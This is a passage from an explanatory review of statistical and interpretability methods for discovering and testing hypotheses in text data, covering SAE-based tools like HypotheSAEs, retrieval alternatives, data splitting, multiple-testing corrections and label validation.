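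They then trained three classifiers on the original labels, one using the single latent, one using 128 latents and one using the raw activations, and scored them against the language models' votes. Overall accuracy was about the same for all three. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the single latent did best and the raw activations did by far the worst. This is the clearest result in the SAE's favour, but the comparison gives an advantage to classifiers that fit the original labels loosely, because one that reproduced those labels perfectly would score zero on the mislabelled sentences. And since overall accuracy was about the same, the single latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

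Kantamneni and colleagues made both discoveries with the SAE first, so they knew what to look for when they examined the baselines. This makes the baselines' success a little less impressive, though a list of top-scoring tokens that is mostly punctuation would be hard to miss.

They concede that SAEs have two advantages. Neuronpedia already has labels for many latents, which saves work. An SAE also separates the differences between two classes into many latents, whereas a probe blends them into a single direction. This separation matters a good deal for generating hypotheses, because a probe for winning headlines would mix surprise, discomfort and photographs, and a researcher wants to know about each of them.

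### How the rival methods work

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other ways of getting hypotheses from texts.

BERTopic, by Maarten Grootendorst, clusters texts and treats each cluster as a topic. Movva and colleagues got hypotheses from it by using a Lasso to pick twenty topics, as they do with SAE latents, and having a language model name them from sample texts and typical words. Like an SAE, BERTopic finds patterns without using the outcome. But it assigns each text to one topic, while an SAE can activate several latents for the same text.

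NLParam, by Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, uses the outcome from the start. It trains a small neural network to predict the outcome from the embeddings, passing all the information through a narrow layer with one unit for each hypothesis the researcher wants. A language model proposes a description of what each unit responds to. A language model then labels every training text by whether it fits the description, and NLParam keeps the description only if these labels improve the prediction. Because the network is trained only to predict the outcome, and not to make each unit represent a single concept, the units can be hard to describe.

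HypoGeniC, by Zhou and colleagues, uses a language model instead of an SAE to propose hypotheses about what distinguishes some labelled examples. It then tests the hypotheses on more examples, raises a hypothesis's score when it predicts correctly, and prompts for new hypotheses using the examples that the current ones get wrong. An SAE can search a whole dataset for patterns, but HypoGeniC depends on the patterns a language model can find in a few examples at a time.

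Earlier work than these systems also separated proposing hypotheses from checking them. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues had a language model read samples from two collections of text and propose how the collections differed, then checked each proposal against more of the texts. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* places this work in the same literature on hypothesis generation.

### The HypotheSAEs comparison

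Movva and colleagues began with datasets where they knew the right answers. They took Wikipedia articles that editors had sorted into narrow categories and assigned each article an outcome of 1 if it belonged to any of the five most common categories and 0 otherwise. A good method should propose those five categories as its hypotheses. They repeated this with fifteen Wikipedia categories and with five topics of bills in Congress.

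They scored the results in two main ways. They paired each hypothesis with a category and calculated the F1 between the texts that fitted the hypothesis and the texts in the category. They also had GPT-4o rate whether the hypothesis and category meant the same thing (1), were related (0.5) or were unrelated (0). HypotheSAEs found the category for episodes of *The Simpsons* almost exactly, with an F1 of 0.92. For battles since 1800, it proposed "is about a historical battle", which also covers all earlier battles and scored only 0.36.

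Each method produced twenty hypotheses on the headlines, Yelp reviews and speeches, where nobody knows the full answer. Movva and colleagues put every hypothesis through the same held-out test.

| Measure | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant of 20, headlines | 15 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Significant of 20, Yelp | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Significant of 20, Congress | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
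| Prediction, headlines (AUC) | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Prediction, Yelp (R²) | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Prediction, Congress (AUC) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Five Wikipedia categories (F1) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Fifteen Wikipedia categories (F1) | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Five bill topics (F1) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Five bill topics (rated similarity) | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
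| Time to generate, Congress | 18 min | 3 min | 15 hours | 10 hours |
| Cost to generate, Congress | $1.29 | $0.19 | $69.92 | $11.02 |

Altogether, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were significant, compared with 24 from NLParam, 23 from BERTopic and 20 from HypoGeniC. The lead is largest on the headlines, where all four methods could use the full training set. BERTopic had only one significant hypothesis there, probably because the two headlines in a pair are for the same article and usually share a topic. It had ten on the speeches, where topics differ between the parties.

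HypotheSAEs leads by much more in the number of significant hypotheses than in prediction. On the headlines, it found three times as many significant hypotheses as NLParam, but its AUC was only 0.03 higher. Its main advantage was finding more separate patterns, many of them weak. That may be more useful than slightly better prediction to a researcher who wants ideas to explore.

The count can include near-duplicates, however. Of the fifteen significant Yelp hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, six are about bad service or badly behaved staff, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management". The joint regression should penalise duplicates, but with 10,000 held-out reviews it can detect a small difference between two concepts that a reader would treat as the same. The gap between 15 and 12 on Yelp may therefore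 mean little.

HypoGeniC predicted the Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, with an R² of 0.78 against 0.76. Movva and colleagues point out that HypoGeniC's most predictive hypotheses, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", nearly restate the rating. Similarly, one of its headline hypotheses, "poses a rhetorical question that may disengage the reader", requires the annotator to judge the headline's effect on readers as well as its content. A hypothesis like that can predict clicks well without explaining much about why people click.

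BERTopic did best only on the rated similarity of its descriptions to the bill topics. With just five topics, the difference between 0.88 and 0.78 amounts to one description being rated "the same" instead of "related". BERTopic also nearly matched HypotheSAEs on F1 for the bills, and on Congress it cost about a seventh as much. When texts divide clearly into topics, clustering seems to be almost as good as HypotheSAEs.

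NLParam and HypoGeniC cost much more than HypotheSAEs because they have a language model label the training texts for every candidate concept, so their cost grows with the dataset. Movva and colleagues estimate that running either on all 200,000 Yelp reviews would take more than $500 and 78 hours. They let these two methods spend up to fifty times as much as HypotheSAEs, which was enough for 20,000 training texts. This is more than either method's creators had used, but on Yelp and Congress HypotheSAEs still had five to ten times as many training texts. HypoGeniC also used its default model, GPT-4o-mini, to both propose and check hypotheses, while the other methods proposed theirs with the stronger GPT-4o, so the weaker model may explain some of HypoGeniC's deficit.

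HypotheSAEs, NLParam and HypoGeniC all found that headlines with a question for the reader did worse, with separation scores of −0.12, −0.12 and −0.11. HypotheSAEs and NLParam also both found that surprise helps. Finding patterns this clear doesn't seem to require an SAE, and it is reassuring that such different methods found the same ones.

### Comparison with earlier studies

A statistically significant hypothesis can already be known. Movva and colleagues checked whether their hypotheses were new by adding them to findings that other researchers had published about the same datasets.

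For Congress, Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with a well-known study by Gentzkow and colleagues, which had identified the two-word and three-word phrases most typical of each party. A regression on 300 of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. HypotheSAEs produced 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant, and adding those 33 to the regression raised the AUC to 0.74. After controlling for the phrases, 28 of the hypotheses remained significant. The hypotheses can also be easier to interpret. Gentzkow and colleagues found that "oil companies" is a Democratic phrase, but the phrase alone doesn't show whether speakers are for or against the companies. The matching hypothesis is "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

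The headline comparison used five hypotheses by Batista and Ross, who had designed a language model method for this dataset and had people validate the results. These five predicted the winning headline with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the fifteen significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.70, and all fifteen remained significant. The full set of twenty HypotheSAEs hypotheses had reached 0.69 on its own, so the five by Batista and Ross added very little to it.

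These tests show that the new hypotheses contain information that the old ones lack. They are weaker evidence of which method is better, because fifteen hypotheses would usually predict more than five. Movva and colleagues had already selected the fifteen for being significant on the held-out headlines, so it isn't very surprising that they remained significant. A concept can also add information to a list of phrases without being new to political scientists, who would probably expect Democrats to criticise tax breaks for the wealthy.

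### Stronger models and retrieval

All of these results depend on language models that are now old. Movva and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and they justified the SAE partly on the grounds that such models could take in only a few examples at a time and reasoned poorly about them. That argument is weaker now, because some current models can read all 8,800 training pairs at once (roughly 350,000 tokens, if a headline is about 20 tokens long). But a model that read them all might still miss a pattern that raises a headline's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, because it may not count every example, as a regression on SAE features does.

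Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs with language models on a related task, describing how one set of model outputs differs from others. On average, the SAE method proposed larger differences than the language models did. They also measured coverage, meaning how fully the hypotheses together capture what is distinctive about the target set. The SAE method's coverage was better in comparisons involving several models, but similar or slightly worse in comparisons of only two. It also cost less, particularly when the same outputs appeared in many comparisons. Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models remain useful for simpler comparisons and for researchers who can afford them. Their results suggest that an SAE is most helpful when there is more text than a language model can easily compare.

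A comparison from July 2026 is less favourable to SAEs. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether methods that need training find anything that a search of the underlying data would not. They stored 26 million activations from Gemma-2-9B in a searchable database, each with the snippet of text it came from. Their system, called HARP, gives a language model agent one activation to explain, without showing it the text behind that activation. The agent works in a loop:

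1. It searches the database for similar activations and reads their snippets.
2. It guesses what the snippets have in common, for example that they are about music.
3. It averages the activations that fit the guess, sometimes subtracting others that don't, to get a direction for the concept.
4. It removes that direction from the original activation and searches again. If music no longer comes up, it accepts the concept and looks for the next one in what is left.

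Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with SAEs and an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. They used 200-document samples from the Wikipedia and bills datasets that Movva and colleagues used, averaged the activations over each document, and asked for its five main concepts. GPT-5-mini scored each list for coverage (how many of the document's main concepts it included) and importance (how central each listed concept was to the document). HARP scored highest on both measures for both datasets, whether the judge compared the lists with the documents or with concepts written by people. They report coverage gains of 1.9 times over SAEs and 1.6 times over activation oracles. They attribute HARP's higher importance scores to its descriptions being more specific than the SAE's, which were often vague.

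Another test used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Each method had to guess the word from an activation, so this was also a search for an unknown concept. The oracle was right or close 80% of the time, HARP 73% and the SAE 51%. HARP needed only one search of its database.

Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that an SAE is like a database that has lost some of its contents, because training compresses a large body of text into a fixed set of latents. If the training data had little about a subject, the SAE can't describe it well, and the only remedy is to train again. HARP's database also contained few legal texts at first, and HARP did badly on the bills. They added a small set of legal documents, none of them from the test, and the results became strong. They present being able to do this as an advantage of HARP, and in practice it would be. But they adjusted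 HARP to one of the two datasets after seeing it fail, and gave the SAE no similar help.

Other aspects of the test may have put the SAE at a disadvantage. The test used a general-purpose SAE with its Neuronpedia labels, whereas Movva and colleagues train a new SAE on each dataset and write new labels for the latents they select. The general-purpose SAE was trained on single-token activations, and an average over a whole document may look quite unlike any of them. A weak result could therefore be due to the labels or the averaging as much as the latents.

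HARP also differs from HypotheSAEs in that it describes what is in one activation and has no step that looks for concepts related to an outcome such as clicks. A researcher could run it on every headline and compare the lists, but each run can take a language model agent up to 25 steps, so running it on thousands of headlines would bring back the expense that HypotheSAEs was designed to avoid. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an even weaker model than the one that wrote the labels for HypotheSAEs. HARP's results are therefore a reason to doubt that SAEs are the best way to list what a text contains, but they don't show how well a strong current model would do if it read the headlines and click rates directly.

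## How should data be divided between finding a hypothesis and testing it?

Every method described so far can return a pattern that exists only by chance, and the risk grows with the number of patterns it searches. Jacob Carlson of Harvard University gives an example in the November 2026 draft of *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*. Suppose the treatment in an experiment changes how often 100 concepts appear in the participants' written answers. A researcher who doesn't know which concepts changed uses an SAE to test 10,000 of them at the usual 5% significance level. Even if the researcher detects all 100 real effects, about 5% of the other 9,900 concepts, or 495, will also pass, so about 83% of the 595 findings will be false.

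A p-value of 0.01 means that a concept with no effect would give a result at least this strong about once in a hundred times. That is fairly good evidence for a concept the researcher chose in advance. It is very weak evidence for a concept the researcher picked out of 10,000 because its p-value was low, since about 99 of the unaffected concepts would have p-values at least as low by chance. Citing that p-value as evidence is double use of data, because the same data was used to choose the concept.

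New data help a great deal, but they don't remove the need for a stricter threshold. Suppose the researcher collects a second set of answers and tests only the 595 findings, again at 5%. About 25 of the 495 false findings will pass again by chance, so if all 100 real effects also pass, a fifth of the surviving findings will be false. This is why Movva and colleagues divided their threshold by twenty when they tested twenty concepts on held-out headlines.

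### Splitting a collection of texts

Researchers can rarely collect a second dataset, so they usually divide the one they have. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) set out a procedure for this in *How to make causal inferences using texts*. They call any rule that turns a text into a measurement a "codebook". A codebook could be a set of instructions for human readers, a topic model, or an SAE latent with a threshold. Researchers usually have to look at some of the texts before they can write a good codebook, but testing it on the same texts causes two problems.

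One risk of finding and testing a hypothesis on the same data is overfitting. A researcher who tries several codebooks may settle on one in which the treated and untreated groups differ by chance. Egami and colleagues stress that this can happen to honest researchers, because revising a codebook is good practice and people easily find reasons for a pattern once they have seen it. Checking the labels doesn't rule out overfitting, because an accurately labeled category can still differ between the groups by chance.

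The other problem arises even if nobody favours one codebook over another. Egami and colleagues illustrate it with four people who each write an answer, two of them after receiving a treatment. Persons 1 and 2 would write about candidates' morals if treated and about taxes if not. Persons 3 and 4 would write about polarization if treated and about immigration if not. If persons 1 and 2 are treated, the answers cover only morals and immigration, so a codebook based on them has two categories. If persons 1 and 3 are treated, the answers cover all four subjects and the codebook has four categories. Statisticians normally judge an estimate by how much it would vary if the treatment had been randomly assigned to different people. Here a different assignment would also change what the researcher measures, so there is no single quantity to estimate.

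Both problems go away if the researcher builds the codebook on one part of the texts and uses the other part only for the test. The researcher can try as many codebooks as they like on the discovery set, but has to fix one before opening the held-out set. Egami and colleagues advise also fixing the labels, some example documents and keywords for each category, and the analysis plan, including any correction for multiple tests. Preprocessing must not use the held-out texts either. With a system like HypotheSAEs, the researcher has to fix the SAE, the selected latents, their labels, the annotator's instructions and the final regression before the test.

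*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* by default puts half the texts in the discovery set and half in the held-out set. More discovery texts allow a more detailed codebook, and more held-out texts give a more precise estimate, so the best division depends on how much text there is. The paper's 2018 version analyzed 113,424 complaints to a US consumer agency and put only 10% in the discovery set, because even a tenth was plenty for finding categories. The discovery set can also include texts from elsewhere if they are similar enough to be useful, but the held-out set has to represent the population the researcher wants to draw conclusions about.

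### Looking back after the test

Egami and colleagues say the most important rule is to use the held-out set only once. If the researcher looks at the results, changes a label and tests again, the held-out texts have become part of the search. Suppose someone tests up to five versions of a concept that has no real effect, stopping when one is significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of a false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Five versions of one concept would overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

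The 2018 version describes a case where Egami and colleagues followed the rule despite a drawback. They asked 1,000 people whether a man who had entered the United States illegally should go to prison, and why. Some read that he had served earlier sentences, one for a violent crime, and the others read that he had never been in prison. The researchers fitted a topic model to half the answers and labelled its topics using three categories they had chosen beforehand (prison, deportation and permission to stay). When they applied the model to the other half, they saw that some labels were wrong, because the answers contained themes that didn't fit the three categories.

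They could have corrected the labels in a few minutes, but the corrected labels would have depended on the test data, so they ran the experiment again with another 1,000 people. This time two of them labelled the topics independently, using only the discovery half, and agreed on a final set before they applied the model to the rest. They reached much the same conclusion as in the earlier rounds, that people who read about the criminal record wrote more about deportation and severe punishment. The first set of wrong labels hadn't led them to a false conclusion, but they had to run the experiment again to know that.

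Many researchers can't collect new test data. Nobody can run another thousand Upworthy experiments from 2014, so a researcher who has used the held-out headlines once can't replace them. Egami and colleagues suggest having a third party, such as a survey firm, withhold the test data until the plan is final. Robertson and colleagues used the Upworthy archive under this kind of arrangement.

Splitting also leaves each step with only part of the data. In ordinary prediction problems, researchers often compensate by swapping the two halves and averaging the results. This doesn't work well for discovering concepts, because the second half may suggest different concepts from the first, and averaging the effect of "surprise" with the effect of "embarrassment" would be meaningless. Carlson similarly rejects swapping because a language model is unlikely to give a latent the same description on both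 halves. Egami and colleagues accept that a different split could lead to a different codebook. They compare this to two research teams who study the same events and validly choose to measure different things.

Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, use a similar split but first test whether the treatment changed the texts at all. They train a model to predict from each text whether its author received the treatment. If the model does better than chance on new texts, the two groups must be writing differently. This is a single test, so it needs no correction for testing thousands of concepts, but it doesn't show what the difference is. To find out, they use a language model, with some human help, to propose themes that distinguish the groups, and then score held-out texts for those themes to estimate the treatment's effect on each. They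 also estimate how much of the difference the themes describe, which is useful because the themes could all pass their tests and still leave out most of what changed.

### Leakage

A split protects against chance patterns only if the two sets are independent. Text collections often contain repeats, which can carry a chance pattern from the discovery set into the test. Upworthy sometimes used the same headline in more than one experiment, so a headline can appear in both sets even if each experiment is assigned entirely to one set. A latent that responds to a quirk of that headline might be selected because the headline won in the discovery set, and then pass the test because the headline won again. Movva and colleagues therefore allowed no headline to appear in both sets, and they recommend this practice to other researchers. This check doesn't catch near-copies, such as a headline with one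 word changed.

The congressional speeches needed different precautions. Movva and colleagues cut speeches of more than ten sentences into ten-sentence excerpts and kept at most the first five from each speech. They put all the excerpts from a speech in the same set, because these share a speaker and usually a subject. In the held-out set they kept only one excerpt per speech, to keep the test data varied. This also makes the p-values more trustworthy, because five excerpts from one speech are closer to one observation than to five, and counting them as five would overstate the certainty of the result.

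Even when each speech is kept whole, the same speaker can appear in both sets. A senator who often mentions North Dakota will have speeches in both, so a latent for North Dakota could pass the held-out test because of one or two people. Passing would show that the pattern holds for other speeches from that Congress, but not that it holds for other politicians. Testing that would require putting all of each speaker's speeches in one set, and testing claims about later years would require holding out a later Congress.

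### Testing every latent on the same texts

Egami and colleagues need a split because they build the codebook from the data. Carlson avoids the split by using an SAE that other researchers had already trained on a large general collection of text, so the experiment's texts can't influence which concepts the codebook contains. The SAE works on the activations of a Gemma language model, and Carlson counts a latent as present in a text if it activates on any token. Carlson drops the latents that never activate and tests all the others, without first selecting promising ones.

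This leaves several thousand tests on a few hundred texts. A Bonferroni correction would be valid, but it is strict in two ways. It allows for the worst possible relation between the tests, although many SAE latents overlap and therefore amount to fewer separate tests. It also guards against even one false finding, which is a high standard for exploratory research. Carlson instead tolerates a few errors and limits the chance that their number reaches k. Statisticians call this chance the k-familywise error rate, or k-FWER:

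k-FWER = Pr(number of false findings ≥ k) ≤ α

The k-familywise error rate is the probability of getting k or more false findings. The Bonferroni correction controls this rate for k = 1. If a procedure controls it for k = 5 at α = 0.05, the chance of five or more false findings is at most 5%. A researcher who gets 17 findings can then be fairly confident that at least 13 are real, but can't tell which 13.

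The procedure comes from the statisticians Romano and Wolf. For an experiment with two groups, it works roughly as follows.

1. For each latent, calculate how much more often it appears in one group than in the other, and divide by the standard error.
2. Simulate what chance alone would produce. Give each text a random multiplier from a normal distribution, multiply the text's deviation from the average on every latent by it, and add up the results for each latent across the texts. Because every latent in a text gets the same multiplier, latents that tend to appear together also rise and fall together in the simulation.
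3. Record the k-th largest result, ignoring signs. Repeat the simulation many times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold.
4. Accept every latent whose real result exceeds the threshold. If fewer than k pass, stop.
5. Otherwise, work out a new threshold using the remaining latents and k − 1 of the accepted ones, since that many could be false. Test the remaining latents against it, and repeat until no more pass.

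Allowing a few false findings lowers the significance threshold. If 10,000 latents were independent, a Bonferroni test would require a result about 4.56 standard errors from zero. Limiting the chance of five or more false findings (k = 5) would lower the threshold to about 3.72, because the fifth-largest of 10,000 chance results is usually well below the largest.

Romano and Wolf studied a fixed number of tests with a growing amount of data. Carlson proves that the procedure also works when there are far more latents than texts, provided that k is small and the sample is large enough. The proof doesn't give a maximum k for a particular dataset, so Carlson suggests a placebo test. The researcher randomly assigns the texts to imaginary treatment groups, so every finding is false, and raises k until the procedure returns too many false findings.

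Some researchers would rather limit the share of false findings than their number. Carlson shows how to turn a limit on the number into a limit on the share. If 162 latents pass with k = 5, probably no more than four of them are false. The researcher could then add the 13 next-strongest latents. Even if all 13 were false, there would probably be no more than 17 false findings out of 175, just under 10%. With only 17 findings, this method can't guarantee a share below 10%, because four false ones would already be 24%.

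### Results from three economic studies

Carlson applied the method to text from three published studies, one of which supplied two experiments. The text counts below exclude the 10% to 20% that Carlson set aside to check the latents' labels.

| Experiment | Texts | Latents tested | Findings, k = 1 | Findings, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
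| News article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Explaining someone's political dissent | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Emails written with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

The first two experiments are by Andre and colleagues. In one, some of the American households taking part read an expert's explanation that pent-up demand after the pandemic had caused inflation. The next day, all the households wrote their own explanations. Andre and colleagues coded the answers by hand for 16 causes and found that reading the expert's explanation raised mentions of pent-up demand by 37.8 percentage points and lowered mentions of the energy crisis by 7.9. Carlson found a latent for words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending" that rose by nearly as much as the hand-coded category for pent-up demand. No latent specifically about energy fell, but several about the war in Ukraine and other countries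 did. Carlson suggests that the expert's explanation drew attention away from international causes in general.

Carlson also found increases in latents for greed and for President Biden taking office, neither of which was in the expert's explanation. Carlson interprets these increases as a sign that an explanation centred on the United States strengthened domestic explanations people already believed. The test supports the increases but not this interpretation. Some of these latents passed only with k = 5. Simulating the correlations helped only slightly here, since with k = 1 the procedure found 106 latents and a plain Bonferroni correction found 97. Most of the additional findings came from tolerating up to four errors.

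In the other inflation experiment, people chose and read a news article about either inflation or tourist attractions in Miami. With k = 1, only three latents passed, and none had a label that fitted well. One responded to "a" or "an" before the word "result". With k = 5, there were 17 findings, including latents for supply and demand, economic jargon and labour shortages. Four false findings among 17 would matter much more than four among 162, so a researcher should treat each of these findings with caution.

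The third experiment, by Bursztyn and colleagues, asked people why someone had joined a campaign against defunding the police. Some saw a tweet suggesting that the person had read an article supporting the campaign before joining, and others saw one suggesting that the person had read it afterwards. The five latents that passed with k = 1 were all about citing or reading articles, which Bursztyn and colleagues had already found by counting phrases. The 15 that passed with k = 5 included one for academic credentials, which rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and one for being persuaded by arguments, which rose by about 7. Bursztyn and colleagues had run separate experiments to investigate both ideas, and the new analysis found signs of them in answers they already had.

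Noy and Zhang gave some professionals access to ChatGPT for a writing task. Carlson analyzed the emails that managers and human resources staff wrote, and found that ChatGPT made the phrase "I hope this email finds you well" more common, increased reassuring and collaborative language, and reduced exclamation marks. Three latents responded to the stock phrase, so the 128 findings don't correspond to 128 different concepts.

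The email study is also the one where the guarantee is least certain. Carlson tested the procedure on simulated experiments, based on the inflation answers, in which the treatment had no effect. The error rate exceeded the limit only in the smallest samples, of 150 texts, and only with k = 1. In larger samples the procedure usually made fewer errors than it allowed. The email study has only 138 texts, so its 46 findings with k = 1 are open to some doubt, although an effect as strong as ChatGPT's on stock phrases is unlikely to be due to chance.

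Carlson didn't preregister the analyses. The method leaves a researcher fewer choices than a hand-made codebook does, but they still choose the SAE, the layer of the language model and k. Someone who ran several SAEs and reported the most interesting result would be searching for a hypothesis again. Carlson recommends fixing these choices beforehand. For k, a researcher can name a few values in advance, such as 1, 5 and 10, and report the smallest at which each finding appears.

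### How much data each approach needs

A full-sample test has a higher threshold because it covers more latents, while splitting the data leaves less for the test. To compare them, suppose there are 10,000 independent latents, and that an effect's strength is the number of standard errors from zero it would average with all the data. With half the data, the same effect would average 1/√2 as many standard errors, or about 71%.

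A Bonferroni test of all 10,000 latents has a threshold of 4.56 standard errors. If the researcher uses half the data to narrow the list to 20, the threshold for testing those on the other half is only 3.02. Halving the data makes the standard error √2 times larger, so this threshold equals 3.02 × √2, or about 4.28, full-sample standard errors. An effect exactly at the threshold would pass only half the time. For an 80% chance of passing (80% power), the effect must exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard errors of the sample being tested. In full-sample standard errors, the required effect is therefore 5.4 for the full-sample test and 5.5 for the split.

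The two seem almost equal only if the real effect is assumed to be among the 20 survivors, and it may not be. Among 10,000 latents with no effect, about 20 would exceed 3.09 in the discovery half by chance, so a real effect has to reach about 3.09 there to be selected. An effect that averages 5.5 on the full sample averages 3.9 in each half. It has roughly a 78% chance of being selected and an 80% chance of then passing the test, so its overall chance is only about 63%. To have an 80% chance of passing both steps, an effect has to average about 6.1 on the full sample.

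| Design | Effect needed for 50% power | Effect needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| All the data, 10,000 latents, Bonferroni | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Half the data, 20 latents, if selection never misses | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Half the data, 20 latents, counting selection misses | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| All the data, 10,000 latents, k = 5 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

The split needs about 27% more data to find the same effect (6.1 versus 5.4). Testing 500 times as many latents raises the threshold by only about half, from 3.02 to 4.56. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it tolerates up to four false findings. If many latents have real effects, a weaker one is more likely to miss out on one of the 20 places, and the calculation favours the split because it doesn't account for this.

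This calculation alone would give little reason to split the data, but the full-sample test needs a complete list of hypotheses in advance, because the correction depends on how many there are. A fixed SAE provides this list, but a person who thinks of a concept after reading the texts doesn't, and neither does a language model that proposes concepts after seeing examples. Nobody can count the concepts that the person or model would have proposed from different data, so researchers need held-out data to test discoveries made in these ways.

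The two designs also test different things. Carlson's guarantee applies to latents, which are named only after they pass, and Carlson scores the names separately on texts set aside for this. In HypotheSAEs, an annotator marks the held-out headlines for the named concept, so the test applies directly to the claim in words. Annotating the full sample for all 288 headline latents would require the large amount of labeling that the SAE is meant to avoid. Losing data to the split matters less when the dataset is large. Movva and colleagues had 200,000 Yelp reviews for discovery and could easily spare 10,000 for the test, whereas a researcher with 138 emails would have had only 69 in each half.

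### When the test uses the variables that defined the groups

A held-out set, however large, gives no protection when a researcher tests whether clusters differ on the variable used to form them. Suppose a researcher scores 200 texts for how emotional they are, and the scores form a single bell curve with no separate groups. The researcher then asks a clustering algorithm to divide half of the texts into two clusters. The algorithm has to put the boundary somewhere, usually near the middle, so one cluster contains the more emotional texts and the other the less emotional ones. If the researcher applies the same boundary to the 100 held-out texts and tests whether the two clusters differ in how emotional they are, the test will find a difference because the boundary divides the texts by that same score.

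If a researcher fixes a boundary at the mean of a normally distributed score and uses it to sort held-out texts into two clusters, the clusters' mean scores will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. With 50 texts in each cluster, that difference will be about 13 standard errors from zero. The same would happen however many new samples the researcher drew, because the test compares the same scores that assigned the texts to clusters. The result shows only that texts above the boundary score higher than texts below it, and is no evidence that the collection contains two kinds of text.

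The statisticians Lucy Gao, Jacob Bien and Daniela Witten showed that splitting a sample fails in this way. Their solution uses all the data but changes the p-value. The new p-value measures how often chance would produce such a large difference among datasets that lead the algorithm to the same clusters, rather than between any two groups. Since clustering makes large differences common, a difference has to be larger to count as evidence than it would under the usual p-value.

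Data thinning, which Gao and Witten later developed with Anna Neufeld and Ameer Dharamshi, instead divides each observation into two independent parts. Suppose a score X has a normal distribution with known variance σ². The researcher draws a random number W from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance, and calculates

X₁ = (X + W)/2 and X₂ = (X − W)/2

The two parts add up to X, and each has half its mean. Their covariance is (Var X − Var W)/4, which is zero because the variances are equal, and for normal variables this means the parts are independent. The researcher can form the clusters using X₁ and compare them using X₂. If there are no real groups, X₂ is unrelated to the boundary between clusters, so the expected difference is zero. If there are two real groups with different means, each part has half the original difference and about 71% of the original noise. The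 signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls by a factor of √2, the same loss as from discarding half the texts.

Thinning depends on knowing the distribution. If the researcher sets the variance of W too low, the covariance is above zero, and some of the false difference returns. This is a serious obstacle for text, because nobody knows the true distribution of an embedding's 1,536 numbers. With word counts, the researcher could toss a coin for each word in a text and put it in one of two piles. The counts in the piles would be independent if word counts followed a Poisson distribution, but a writer who uses an unusual word once is likely to use it again, so the two piles would still resemble each other.

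The main test in HypotheSAEs avoids this problem, as does the version of BERTopic that Movva and colleagues compared it with. Both define their latents or topics from the words of headlines and then test them against clicks, which are separate information. The problem would arise if someone grouped the headlines by their embeddings and then reported, as a discovery about Upworthy, that one group was significantly more emotional than another.

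## Does the feature track the concept it is named after?

A hypothesis that passes a properly held-out test is unlikely to be a chance pattern, but it can still be wrong about which concept is involved. The texts that activate a latent may share something other than the concept in its label. Or the label may seem to fit only because the named concept usually occurs alongside something else, as surprise might occur alongside video in the Upworthy headlines.

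The harm from a wrong label depends on whether the researcher tests the named concept or the latent itself. HypotheSAEs tests the named concept, so a poor label for a good latent mostly means a missed discovery, as in the Yelp experiment. Carlson tests the latents before naming them, as researchers who study language model internals often do, so a wrong label misdescribes a sound statistical result.

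### Scoring a label on new text

The usual check uses the label as a classifier. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described one such method, detection scoring, in July 2024. A language model reads the label and a mix of texts, then picks the texts it expects to activate the latent. The SAE's activations supply the right answers, so nobody has to label the texts by hand.

EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad and has high recall but low precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow and has high precision but low recall.

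The score depends heavily on which texts the judge sees. For each latent, EleutherAI used fifty activating texts, five from each tenth of the activation range, and twenty random texts that didn't activate it. Few random texts contain the word "stop", so a judge with the broad label would correctly reject nearly all of them, and the label would score well despite its low precision. EleutherAI acknowledged that random texts are a weak test of precision. A stronger test would use near misses, such as a text about a bus stop. EleutherAI also asked a language model to write ten new texts to fit each label. For many labels, the new texts didn't activate the latent, either because the label left out something essential or because the model wrote poor examples.

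Carlson's *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* treats the detection score as an estimate with a margin of error. The score is the share of held-out texts on which the judge's yes-or-no answer matches the latent's presence or absence. Carlson did not use these texts to test the latents or to label them, so an ordinary confidence interval is valid. In the first inflation experiment, Carlson held out 15% of the answers, or about 134, so an accuracy of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. Carlson counts a finding as well interpreted if its label scores above 0.75, but some labels that score just above this threshold probably have a true accuracy below it.

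The interval is valid only for a label that the researcher chose without using these texts. If a researcher scores three labels on them and reports the best score, that score will be too high on average. For three labels that each have a true accuracy of 0.75, the best score on 134 texts would average about 0.78 if their errors were independent. Carlson recommends a statistical correction for this. The researcher could also choose the label on one set of texts and score it on another.

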